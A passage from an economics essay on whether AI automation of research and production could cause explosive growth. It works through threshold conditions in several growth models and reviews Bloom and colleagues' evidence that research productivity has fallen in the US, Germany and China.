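In the fourth example, an AI system improves its own intelligence. If each improvement speeds up the next enough, intelligence explodes first and the economy may follow. Whether the economy does depends on physical work. Unlimited intelligence adds little to output directly if people still have to move and assemble things, but it could help researchers find better ways to do so. Aghion and colleagues note that natural laws may cap this kind of progress.

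One of their objections to all four examples is that the search for ideas may slow down by itself. The notation here can mislead, because the passage gives the yearly increase in A as A^(1+φ), which makes φ the exponent in the growth rate and omits research effort. If the equation describes a fixed research effort, the spillover as defined in the idea production function is 1 + φ, and their threshold of 0 corresponds to the usual φ = 1. If it is shorthand for their second example, with the growing stock of machines included, φ is the usual spillover and the threshold really is 0. They then cite evidence that innovation is getting harder. Falling research productivity shows that the usual φ is below 1, which would rule out an explosion on the first reading. On the second, φ could still be between 0 and 1, which is high enough for an explosion.

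### The condition for one research sector

Charles Jones gave a simple formula for partly automated research in 2022. Suppose people make the goods, machines do a share f of research tasks, and ρ is 0. Output and the stock of machines grow at g + n, where g is the growth rate of technology and n is population growth. The number of human researchers grows at n. Research effort therefore grows at f(g + n) + (1 − f)n, which simplifies to n + fg. Steady growth requires research effort to grow at βg, so

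g = n / (β − f)

Without automation, the growth rate is n/β. With fully automated research it is the n/(β − 1) derived earlier, or about 0.5 percent a year at β = 3.1 and 1 percent population growth. Automation raises growth far more when β is lower. At β = 0.5 and the same population growth, automating a quarter of research doubles growth from 2 to 4 percent, and automating 40 percent raises it to 10 percent. Once the automated share f reaches 0.5, growth no longer settles at a steady rate, because each discovery funds enough extra research to offset the added difficulty.

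The formula leaves out machines used to produce goods, which strengthen the feedback. Let 1 − α be the labour share (the share of income that goes to workers), and let f_Y be the fraction of people's tasks in goods production that machines take over. The automated share in research is now written f_A, and the population is assumed constant.

If technology improves by 1 percent, output at first rises by 1 percent. The extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and so on. Only the part of production that still depends on people, (1 − α)(1 − f_Y), limits this process. Once the stock of machines has caught up, output and machines have both risen by 1/((1 − α)(1 − f_Y)) percent. With a labour share of 0.6 and no further automation of goods production, both rise by 1.67 percent. Research effort rises by f_A times as much.

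Keeping the growth rate of technology steady requires research effort to rise by β percent, so growth accelerates if

f_A / ((1 − α)(1 − f_Y)) > β

which is the same as

f_Y + f_A / ((1 − α)β) > 1

The condition can be turned round to find how large φ has to be.

| What machines do | Labour share before automation | φ required for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Half of research | 0.6 | Above 0.17 |
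| All research, with goods made by labour alone | 1 | Above 0 |
| All research | 0.6 | Above −0.67 |
| All research and half of people's tasks in goods production | 0.6 | Above −2.33 |
| All research and all goods production | 0.6 | Any φ below 1 |

The second row is Aghion and colleagues' second example. In the last row, φ can be arbitrarily low. This is because an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, can keep growing without new ideas, and even slow technological progress then makes its growth accelerate.

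The estimate of −2.1 for the whole economy, whose measurement the next section examines, does not meet the condition in the third row but meets the one in the fourth. With β = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, automating general research alone makes the left side of the condition 1/(0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54. A 1 percent improvement in technology then pays for research that yields another 0.54 percent, which pays for another 0.29 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.2 percent. Long-run growth would be a little over twice what population growth alone could support, but it would not explode. For the left side to exceed 1, machines would also have to take over 46 percent of the tasks people do in goods production.

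For the same reason, Trammell and Korinek doubt that automating research is enough by itself. But they expect a period of much faster growth first, since the world could put a great deal of computing power into research before running short of workers to build more chips. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months.

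They also doubt that research would stay the only automated activity. Machines that can do every job are possible in principle, and a burst of research would bring them closer. An otherwise temporary surge could therefore become permanent by moving the economy from the third row of the table to the last. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because it doesn't establish when the machines would arrive, and the surge might fade before researchers finish developing them.

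The returns to research could also be higher for AI than the estimate for people suggests. If λ is not 1, the condition uses the returns to research, r = λ/β, instead of 1/β. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that r would be about 0.6, rather than about a third, if researchers' average ability did not fall. Copies of an AI system avoid that fall. With a labour share of 0.6, the condition then gives 0.6/0.6, which is exactly on the threshold.

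### The capital exponent of 0.68 and the case against it

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, approach the same condition from the other end. They assume that AI can substitute for people everywhere, so output depends only on technology and capital, including AI workers. They then ask how strongly diminishing returns to capital would have to set in to prevent an explosion. If 1 percent more capital raises output by b percent, growth explodes when

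r + b > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.32 for the US economy, so b has to be above 0.68. This condition is the one-sector condition with all research automated, because 1 − b is the part of production that machines cannot expand. (Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for what is β here, and β for b.)

In a fully automated economy, b should be close to 1, since doubling the factories and AI workers should roughly double output. Land and other natural resources could lower b because we can't duplicate them. But Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent, which suggests a b of about 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.68.

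Erdil and Besiroglu also make an argument that doesn't depend on new ideas. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If software could do an average worker's job on that hardware, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could expand its AI workforce fast enough to grow by more than 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth. This is a looser standard than growth that keeps rising. Even so, they give widespread automation followed by explosive growth only about even odds this century, mainly because of regulation, scarce inputs and uncertainty about how fast automation would proceed.

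The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies directly to them. The think tank accepts that AI may speed up growth dramatically for a time, but doubts that growth could ever stay at 30 percent. It objects that such models produce steady growth only if returns to capital are exactly constant. If returns diminish slightly, growth fades away, and if they increase slightly, output accelerates toward infinity.

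That is true of a model with fixed technology, where steady growth requires b to be exactly 1, but not of Erdil and Besiroglu's result, which holds for every b above 0.68. The finding that ideas are getting harder to find also doesn't undercut their result in the way the critique suggests, because their r of 0.32 already reflects it. If research productivity were constant, β would be 0 and r would be infinite.

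The critique is stronger when it questions whether r would stay at 0.32. The Foundation for American Innovation expects r to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and compares AI workers to the migrants in Qatar, who are so numerous that another one adds very little. The comparison is weak, since an economy that builds AI workers can also build the equipment they need. But no one has observed r at research efforts hundreds of times today's, and if the number of possible technologies is finite, r must eventually approach zero. With b at 0.95, an explosion only requires r to be above 0.05, so r could fall to about a sixth of its estimated value, and the economy could grow a lot, before the condition failed.

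Its next objection is that progress on one product may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may keep getting better at making pizza, but people tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily improve hamburgers. Growth models that spread researchers over more products rely on this idea. In these models, more researchers do not permanently raise growth, so more machines wouldn't either.

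We can't answer this objection with Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, because they assume the other theory. Most of the literature does too. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists many papers on AI and growth that use it. Their agreement that explosive growth is possible is therefore weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Trammell and Korinek's review describes two reasons growth might not explode in the rival models. Adding researchers at the same time may stop helping beyond some point. Or innovation may become so rapid that firms stop investing in it, because a competitor would overtake each new product before it had earned back its costs. But these models limit technological progress, not the number of machines. If machines also made all the goods, steady technological progress would still produce ever faster growth, as in the first example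 of Aghion and colleagues.

Explosive growth doesn't require owners to put all their income into more machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, people consume 80 percent of output, and investment is worthwhile because it allows more consumption later. This answers part of the critique's final objection, which is that somebody has to want the output and that an economy whose owners only bought more machines would end up with something like China's empty cities. The objection is stronger when it says that people may want other people to serve them. Coffee machines have long been able to pour coffee, yet customers in Washington still pay baristas several times the Indian wage to do it. If people spend a growing share of a growing income on such services, part of the economy will remain unautomated however capable machines become.

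### Spillovers between research sectors

The analysis so far has used a single β for all research. But progress in chips is far easier to sustain than progress in the economy as a whole, and better chips can speed up research in every other field. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a colleague, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive.

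In a version with four sectors, the amount of work AI can do depends on the number of machines, the quality of the hardware and the efficiency of the software. Suppose this amount rises by 1 percent. Software research then rises by f_S percent, which is enough to improve software by f_S/β_S percent. Hardware improves by f_H/β_H percent in the same way. General research raises technology by f_A/β_A percent, and output and the number of machines by 1/(1 − α) times as much. Finally, AI workers who make goods add f_Y percent to output, and so to the stock of machines. All four effects increase the amount of work AI can do. If they add up to more than the original 1 percent, the process feeds on itself:

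f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) + f_Y > 1

The first two terms describe a technological feedback loop, in which AI improves the technology it runs on. The other two describe an economic loop, in which AI makes the economy richer and the added income pays for more AI. Without the first two terms, the condition is the same as the one for a single research sector.

β is about 0.2 for hardware, based on the history of computer chips, and about 1 for software, which a later section discusses. It is 3.1 for general research, and the labour share is 0.6. Full automation would contribute 5 from hardware research, 1 from software research, 0.54 from general research and 1 from goods production, for a total of 7.54. If machines take over the same fraction f of tasks in all four areas, growth explodes when 7.54 × f exceeds 1, or when f is above about 13 percent.

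| Where machines take over tasks | Combined strength at full automation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Hardware and software research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and goods production | 7.54 | 13% |

These percentages are very low because of hardware. Trammell and Korinek point out that estimating r = 5 from the history of chips assumes that chip-making got no help from other industries. If advances in optics, chemistry or materials contributed, the returns to chip research alone are lower than the estimate implies.

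Engineers already use software for much of chip design, and about a third of research spending in rich countries goes to machines and other capital. Most laboratory equipment isn't AI and would not count towards the 20 percent. Still, if passing such a low threshold were enough to accelerate growth, one might expect clearer signs of it by now. Either the returns to hardware research are overstated or the Cobb-Douglas assumption, under which a fixed share of tasks always has the same power, is too generous.

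Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors. It reaches a singularity, the date on which output would become infinite, within six years. The four-term condition helps explain why. Software research contributes 1, which puts the economy on the threshold, and the other three sectors add 0.05 × 6.54, or about 0.33. Hardware accounts for three quarters of that addition.

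The result is therefore sensitive to the estimate of β for software. If that β were 1.5, software's contribution would be 0.67 and the total would be almost exactly 1. At any higher β, growth would not explode without more automation elsewhere. The simulation is good evidence that growth can become self-reinforcing before AI automates most of the economy, but the six-year figure depends on β for software, which nobody knows well.

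### Weak links

The low thresholds depend on ρ being 0. With the strong bottlenecks described earlier, the pace of automation matters more than the share of tasks already automated. If automation proceeds at a steady pace, progress in Clancy's example is equally fast whether robots do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent, and it accelerates without limit only when they do all of them.

Suppose machines do half of all research tasks, people do the other half, and ρ is −1. The feedback then weakens as the number of machines per human researcher rises. If the economy has as many machines as human researchers, 1 percent more machines raises research effort by 0.5 percent, the same as in the Cobb-Douglas case. With ten times as many machines as people, the gain is 0.09 percent, and with a hundred times as many it is 0.01 percent. An economy could therefore pass the threshold and start to accelerate,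 then stop accelerating because it had built so many machines.

But suppose machines take over 90 percent of the tasks while still outnumbering people a hundred to one. One percent more machines then raises research effort by 0.45 percent, and the feedback is nearly back to its original strength. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. The condition on φ or β is no longer sufficient by itself, since the share of tasks left to humans must also shrink fast enough to keep up with the growing number of machines.

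Charles Jones, whose formula shows how automation can raise growth, recently argued that this would take a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) first estimate that the productivity of machines in the US has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than everything else that raises productivity. Yet if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, the private business sector would have had essentially no TFP growth through 2023. Better machines had little effect on total output unless they also spread to new tasks.

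They also explain why automation tends to pay off slowly. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker for the task, so it gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes over the following years, because the machine keeps improving rapidly while the worker would have improved slowly.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth as both research and goods production are automated. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and reaches 5 percent a year or more in every scenario they consider. But output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19 percent higher by 2060. That amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first two decades of the simulation and 0.7 in the next two.

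Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually take over the last few tasks. If they do, income becomes infinite in finite time. If people keep even a small set of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them, and workers' share of income rises towards 100 percent. In a third case, the shares of capital and labour stay constant. Income per person looks much the same in all three cases for the first 75 years. Weak links therefore delay the explosion in this model but do not necessarily prevent it, because the calibrated economy passes the threshold for explosive growth once automation is included.

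Much of the gap between six years and most of a century comes from how fast machines take over tasks. Davidson and colleagues start with AI that already does all software research. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to past automation, which was never that fast. They estimated that history by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did at different dates. They call these estimates the weak link in their results and warn that the numbers will change.

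## The evidence that research productivity has fallen

The calculations so far have mostly used a β of 3.1 for the whole economy and about 0.2 for computer chips. Both numbers come from a 2020 study in the *American Economic Review* by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as growth per effective researcher, so for every case they needed a data series for growth and another for research effort, which was harder to construct.

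### Turning research spending into researchers

Records of research spending are easier to find than counts of researchers, but spending can rise either because there are more researchers or because each one costs more. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. A laboratory that spends $1 million when these graduates earn an average of $10,000 counts as 100 effective researchers, as does one that spends $10 million when they earn $100,000.

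Adjusting research spending only for ordinary inflation can make research productivity appear to fall when it is constant. Suppose φ is 1, so that 100 researchers produce the same growth rate forever. Wages rise with technology, so the researchers cost more every year even after inflation, and growth divided by inflation-adjusted spending falls.

Dividing research budgets by wages also deals with two other problems. It accounts for spending on equipment as well as labour by converting the whole budget into the number of people it could have hired. And it gives less weight to later recruits, who earn less if laboratories hire the best researchers first.

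The method may exaggerate the growth of research effort. Far more people go to college than in the 1940s, so the average graduate may be less able than before. If so, graduate incomes have risen more slowly than pay for a given level of ability. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate incomes and got similar results.

Census Bureau data on American manufacturing firms allow a more direct check because they include the number of scientists. Using that number to measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 6.0 percent a year. Their main estimate from the same data, which measures effort by spending, was a fall of 7.8 percent a year.

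### Why they study single products as well as the whole economy

National totals can mislead if a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. An economy might have 100 products with 10 researchers improving each one, and later have 500 products, still with 10 researchers each. If every product improves as fast as before, the economy has five times as many researchers but grows no faster. Research productivity then seems to have fallen by 80 percent, even though it is unchanged for each product. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products, such as chips and corn.

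Evidence from single products can miss progress that comes from new ones. Engineers may find it ever harder to improve the steam engine while others invent the electric motor, and then the computer. Bloom and colleagues respond with national figures. If nobody could improve existing products at all, growth would come entirely from new ones, and we should compare total growth with the total number of researchers. Research productivity falls on that comparison too.

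They acknowledge the remaining possibility that all the additional researchers went into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones as successfully as ever. They think this is unlikely because no existing growth model with a rising population predicts it. The argument is reasonable but theoretical, and they have no separate count of the people who invent new products.

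Bloom and colleagues could also study only products with good data on both progress and research effort. In a 2018 presentation, they listed several others, including the internal combustion engine, solar panels and genome sequencing, that they had considered but dropped because they could not measure the research input. The case studies are therefore not a random sample of technologies.

### The US economy

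For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by average TFP growth in each decade. They measure research spending by investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products. This is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. Most of this decline comes from the increase in effective researchers, since slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of less than 2.

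According to Bloom and colleagues, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. Research effort grew 4.3 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years, which fits with the slowdown in economic growth.

Research productivity fell unevenly, with most of the decline coming before the end of the 1980s. It fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, and it rose slightly in the 1990s. Since the 1980s the decline has averaged roughly 2.5 percent a year, about half the long-run rate of 5.1 percent. A forecast that simply extends the long-run rate would ignore this slowdown.

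### Computer chips

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips by Moore's law. Doubling every two years is a constant growth rate of about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. They measure research effort from the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers worldwide.

Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, which means research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

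Deciding which spending to count is difficult because chip firms do other research too. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. If Bloom and colleagues count each firm's research in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the factor falls from 18 to 8. A broader count raises it to 26. Using Intel alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

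Bloom and colleagues also measured progress by the semiconductor industry's TFP and found that research productivity fell by a factor of between 5 and 13 from 1975 to 2011, depending on which spending they counted. The decline therefore does not depend on using transistor counts, although its size is uncertain.

### Crops

Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues compare the growth of yields per acre with public and private research spending on each crop. Their narrow measure of research effort covers work on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. Their broad measure adds work on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

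| Crop, 1969–2009 | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity per year | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | ×23 | −9.9% | ×5.3 | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | ×23 | −7.3% | ×7.3 | −4.4% |
| Cotton | ×11 | −3.4% | ×1.7 | +1.3% |
| Wheat | ×6.1 | −6.1% | ×2.0 | −3.3% |

The broad measure gives a smaller decline for every crop, and for cotton research productivity rises. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they look, but cotton is an exception on this measure. Neither measure is clearly right. Pesticides raise yields, so leaving out research on them understates the research effort, but the broad measure may include work that has little effect on yields.

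Bloom and colleagues argue that a move onto poorer land, which would hold yields down even if seeds improved, is unlikely to explain their results. They point out that the area planted with some of these crops has shrunk, and that land quality would have had to fall implausibly fast to account for the results. They also find the same pattern within individual states.

### Medicine

Percentage growth is a poor measure of medical progress because life expectancy does not grow exponentially. In the United States, it has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues therefore ask whether a given research effort still yields as many new drugs or saves as many years of life as before. This is the less demanding meaning of "as easy to find as in the past", which corresponds to φ = 0.

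Drug research fails that test. Between 1970 and 2015, research effort in the pharmaceutical industry grew by 6.0 percent a year, while research productivity, measured as new drugs approved per effective researcher, fell by 3.5 percent a year. Productivity had dropped by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall decline by a factor of 5. Counting approvals gives minor and major drugs equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at deaths from particular diseases.

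The number of years of life saved by progress against a disease is estimated by multiplying three numbers: the share of deaths the disease causes, the average years of life lost by a person who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. Suppose cancer causes a quarter of deaths, people who die of it lose 10 years of life on average, and its death rate falls by 4 percent. The gain is 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. The actual figure for cancer peaked at slightly more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

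"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" had no good data on research spending by disease, so it measured research on each disease by the number of scientific publications about it and, separately, by the number reporting clinical trials.

| Disease | Period | Publications | Research productivity per year | Clinical trials | Research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | ×3.5 | −0.6% | ×14 | −5.1% |
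| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | ×5.9 | −6.8% | ×16 | −10.1% |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | ×5.1 | −3.7% | ×24 | −7.2% |

For cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each publication of a clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later, which a constant φ cannot capture.

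This case study has the weakest measure of effort of them all. Scientists may publish more papers for the same amount of work, and doctors may run trials that an earlier generation would have skipped. The result for all cancers is close to zero on one measure and large on the other, so it doesn't support any particular rate of decline.

### Firms

Chips, crops and medicine are only a small part of the economy, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded American firms that report research spending. They measured each firm's progress by the growth of its sales, market value, number of employees or sales per employee, averaged over a decade, reasoning that firms with better ideas tend to grow.

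Among the 469 firms with three decades of sales data, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, or 11.1 percent a year. Across all samples, the annual decline ranged from 4.2 to 14.5 percent. In the samples based on sales, research productivity rose in 12 to 22 percent of firms and was roughly constant in fewer than 5 percent.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, on the grounds that falling sales do not come from innovation. This could bias the results, so the paper also reports estimates that include such firms and treat any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent. For the three-decade sample, research productivity then falls by a factor of 7.9 instead of 9.2.

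A larger concern is that firms grow for many reasons besides research. In the sample that follows sales over two decades, research effort rose by 6.8 percent a year and research productivity fell by 13.6 percent a year. About half the fall therefore came from slower sales growth, and firms often grow more slowly as they mature, whatever happens to their research. The evidence from firms is useful because it covers many industries, but we can learn less about ideas from it than from the evidence on chips or crops.

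### How β follows from the data

An annual rate of decline does not by itself measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, because it also depends on how much progress researchers made that year. The idea production function separates the two. With λ = 1, research productivity is θ/A^β, so it falls by β percent whenever technology improves by 1 percent. That gives

β = rate at which research productivity falls / growth rate of technology

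For chips, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the economy, Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper divided a decline of about 5 percent a year by TFP growth of about 1.5 percent to get a β of 3.4. The published value is 3.1, which makes φ equal to −2.1. Small differences in measured growth change β noticeably. Dividing 5.1 by 1.5 gives 3.4, while dividing it by 1.65 gives 3.1.

| Case | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Researchers needed for the same growth after technology doubles |
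|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | ×1.15 |
| Listed firms (sales, three decades) | 11.1% | 1.1 | ×2.1 |
| US economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | ×8.6 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 6.2% | 4.5 | ×23 |
| Corn, seeds only | 9.9% | 7.2 | ×147 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β in the table. Each doubling of transistor density made the next doubling only about 15 percent harder, whereas a doubling of TFP makes further growth more than eight times as hard. This gap is very large, though its exact size is uncertain because β depends on the unit of measurement.

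The productivity of chip research fell quickly because the industry expanded that research so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms found the expansion worthwhile because almost every other industry uses chips. A high annual rate of decline in research productivity can therefore be a sign of rapid progress.

The same formula implies that growth will eventually slow if research effort grows more slowly. The figures in the 2018 presentation by Bloom and colleagues fit this prediction. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1 percent from 2002 to 2014. TFP growth in the private business sector was 1.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.7 percent from 2003 to 2015. Dividing the growth in researchers by 3.1 gives 1.0 and 0.7 percent. The close match is partly luck, because growth should take decades to approach the rate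 the formula gives.

### How firm the estimates are

All these values of β assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues chose that value partly because economists don't agree on another, and partly because their measure of effort already gives less weight to less able researchers. They also repeated the analysis with λ = 3/4, which means that doubling the number of researchers produces only about 1.7 times as many ideas. Research productivity for the whole economy then falls by 4.1 percent a year, instead of the 5.3 percent given in the working paper's summary. For chips, it falls by 5.1 percent instead of 6.8 percent. Research productivity still falls in nearly every case, although the small decline for all cancers, measured by publications, becomes a small rise.

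β falls along with the rate of decline. On the working paper's figures, β for the economy drops from 3.4 to about 2.6, and φ rises from −2.4 to −1.6. But the returns to research, λ/β, hardly change, at 0.29 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. Ideas get harder to find more slowly, but extra researchers also help less, and the two changes almost cancel out. The time in which research effort must double is therefore about 13 years in either case. The estimate of φ depends on λ, while the estimate of how much research the economy needs does not.

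Understating growth by the same amount every year would not explain the measured fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues point out that research effort in their data doubles every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity had been constant, true growth would have doubled just as often. No one has observed such an acceleration, and a constant understatement would not hide it.

This argument convincingly supports the claim that research productivity fell, and so that φ is below 1, but it gives much weaker support for the estimate that φ is −2.1. If true TFP growth had been 1 percentage point higher in every year, research productivity would still have fallen by more than 4 percent a year, but β would be below 2 instead of 3.1. That difference matters for AI because the conditions for explosive growth depend on the size of β.

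Bloom and colleagues directly observe spending, wages, and outcomes such as crop yields and transistor counts. They calculate research productivity as a ratio from these data, and its fall is about as well established as the data themselves. Estimating β requires the further inference that research productivity fell *because* the stock of ideas grew. The formula assumes that θ, the constant in the idea production function, stayed the same. If regulation grew stricter, or firms did more research merely to protect their market position, θ would have fallen, and the formula would wrongly count that fall as part of β.

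Chip-making also benefits from discoveries in other fields. This would create a false decline in research productivity only if the benefit had shrunk over time, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it has.

### Germany and China

The United States led the world in technology for most of this period, so its experience might be unusual. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the firm-level method to Germany and China. For Germany they used an annual survey from 1992 to 2017 that includes many small companies, half of them with 31 employees or fewer. For China they used companies listed on the domestic stock market from 2001 to 2019. As in the American study, they left out decades in which a firm shrank and compared the rest.

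| Measure of progress | Germany: effort per year | Germany: research productivity per year | China: effort per year | China: research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8% | −7.8% | +21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | +2.8% | −7.0% | +24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per employee | +1.5% | −2.4% | +21.0% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | +4.9% | −3.7% | – | – |
| Market value | – | – | +21.2% | −29.3% |

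German research productivity has fallen by an average of 5.2 percent a year. In *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, Böing and Hünermund (2023) calculate that at this rate it halves every 13 years, the same as in the United States.

The American figure of 13 years is for the whole economy, while the German one is for individual firms, so the two match less closely than they appear to. The four comparable American results, for listed firms followed over two decades, show research productivity falling by an average of 11 percent a year, or halving about every six years. Research productivity in German firms therefore fell about half as fast as in listed American firms. Some of that difference may come from the samples, since the German survey includes many small private companies. The survey covers nearly 65,000 firms, but the German results use only the 230 to 1,317 that answered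 often enough.

Boeing and Hünermund do not estimate β for either country, so their results cannot confirm a φ of −2.1. The results do support the finding that research productivity fell outside the United States.

Research productivity in China fell by an average of 23.8 percent a year, which halves it in about three years. A fall this fast is weak evidence of how hard new ideas are to find at the frontier of technology, because Chinese firms were expanding research by more than 20 percent a year from a low base, and many were still learning to do what foreign firms already could. In a policy brief, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) attribute the fall partly to diminishing returns from this catching up, and partly to government policy that directed research towards self-sufficiency and national security. By the end of the period, between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, the decline had slowed to 7.3 percent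 a year, which is within the range of the German estimates.

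## Whether falling research productivity means that ideas are harder to find

Bloom and colleagues measured how much growth the economy gets from each researcher. They did not count ideas. Growth per researcher depends on both the number of ideas and what each idea is worth:

growth per researcher = ideas per researcher × growth per idea

Either factor could have fallen for reasons other than φ. Researchers may duplicate one another's work, be less able on average than their predecessors, lack equipment or work on the wrong projects. Firms may also have become worse at turning ideas into output, which would slow growth even if research were going as well as ever. If any of these contributed to the decline, the true φ is higher than −2.1.

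Whether AI could accelerate growth depends on why research productivity has fallen. An economy that could copy its best AI researcher would overcome a shortage of able people, but slow adoption of new ideas would still limit its growth, however many researchers it had.

Duplication alone cannot explain the decline. If φ were 1, growth would depend only on research effort. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has fallen by almost half, so λ would have to be about −0.2 to fit both figures. Doubling the number of researchers would then reduce progress by about 12 percent. But duplication can't push λ below 0, because researchers who chase the same discovery waste their time but don't undo each other's work.

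### Estimates that put φ near 1

Some economists have estimated φ directly by relating the flow of new ideas to research effort and the stock of existing ideas. Ang and Madsen (2015) did this in *What Drives Ideas Production Across the World?*, using data from 1870 to 2010 for Europe, the countries Europeans settled and the Asian Tiger economies. Their estimate was the φ of 0.98 mentioned earlier. In their equation, a growing variety of products dilutes research effort, and they concluded that this dilution had cancelled out the expansion of research.

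Research productivity also fell for single products such as chips and corn, so dilution can explain at most part of the decline. The evidence for dilution is also indirect, because it uses population size as a proxy for product variety. Almeida and colleagues estimate the strength of dilution at −0.013, which would mean practically no dilution in the equation as they print it.

Long historical series also make φ hard to estimate. If technology grows steadily by 2 percent a year, the flow of new ideas is always 2 percent of the stock, so the two rise in proportion, as if φ were 1. This happens whatever the true value of φ. If φ is −2.1, for example, the flow keeps up with the stock only because research effort grows 3.1 times as fast as technology. To find the true φ, economists have to separate the contribution of research effort from that of the stock, which is difficult when both rise smoothly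 for decades. If they measure effort badly, they attribute some of its contribution to the stock, and their estimate of φ moves towards 1.

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated the equation for American firms and found that a larger stock of knowledge helps firms produce new knowledge. According to Almeida and colleagues, the paper's estimates of φ range from 1.02 to 1.24, and λ is about −0.1. Klüppel and Knott agree that research productivity has fallen, but they reject the explanation that ideas are being fished out, partly because the best firms' research productivity has risen. They suspect that companies now leave too much research to universities, which upsets the balance between research and development, and that firms have become worse at managing research.

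An estimate of λ = −0.1 implies that ten times as many researchers would find about a fifth fewer ideas, which is hard to believe. We would expect a φ above 1 and a λ near 0 together if the method wrongly attributed researchers' work to the stock of knowledge. If both estimates were right, AI research would be less able to accelerate growth than if φ were −2.1, because adding machine researchers would not produce more ideas.

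Klüppel and Knott also found that research productivity fell from year to year even after they accounted for knowledge and research labour. They measured this decline with year effects, which capture whatever changed for all firms at once. If all firms draw on the same stock of ideas, and that stock is becoming harder to add to, the difficulty would affect them all at once and could therefore appear in the year effects instead of in φ.

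### Less able researchers

The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most talented people were already researchers, the newcomers have lowered the average talent of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate the size of this decline in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*.

Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from pay, because nobody has measured it directly between 1960 and 2017. In a survey that follows college graduates from job to job, people who leave research earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that people who are close to choosing other work over research are less able than the average researcher. Pay among researchers and among other graduates has also become more unequal since 1960, which we would expect if colleges now admit people with a wider range of abilities. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model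 of career choice to these facts and find that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent over the period, mainly because many more people went to college.

If so, dividing research spending by graduates' incomes, as Bloom and colleagues do, does not fully correct for weaker recruits.

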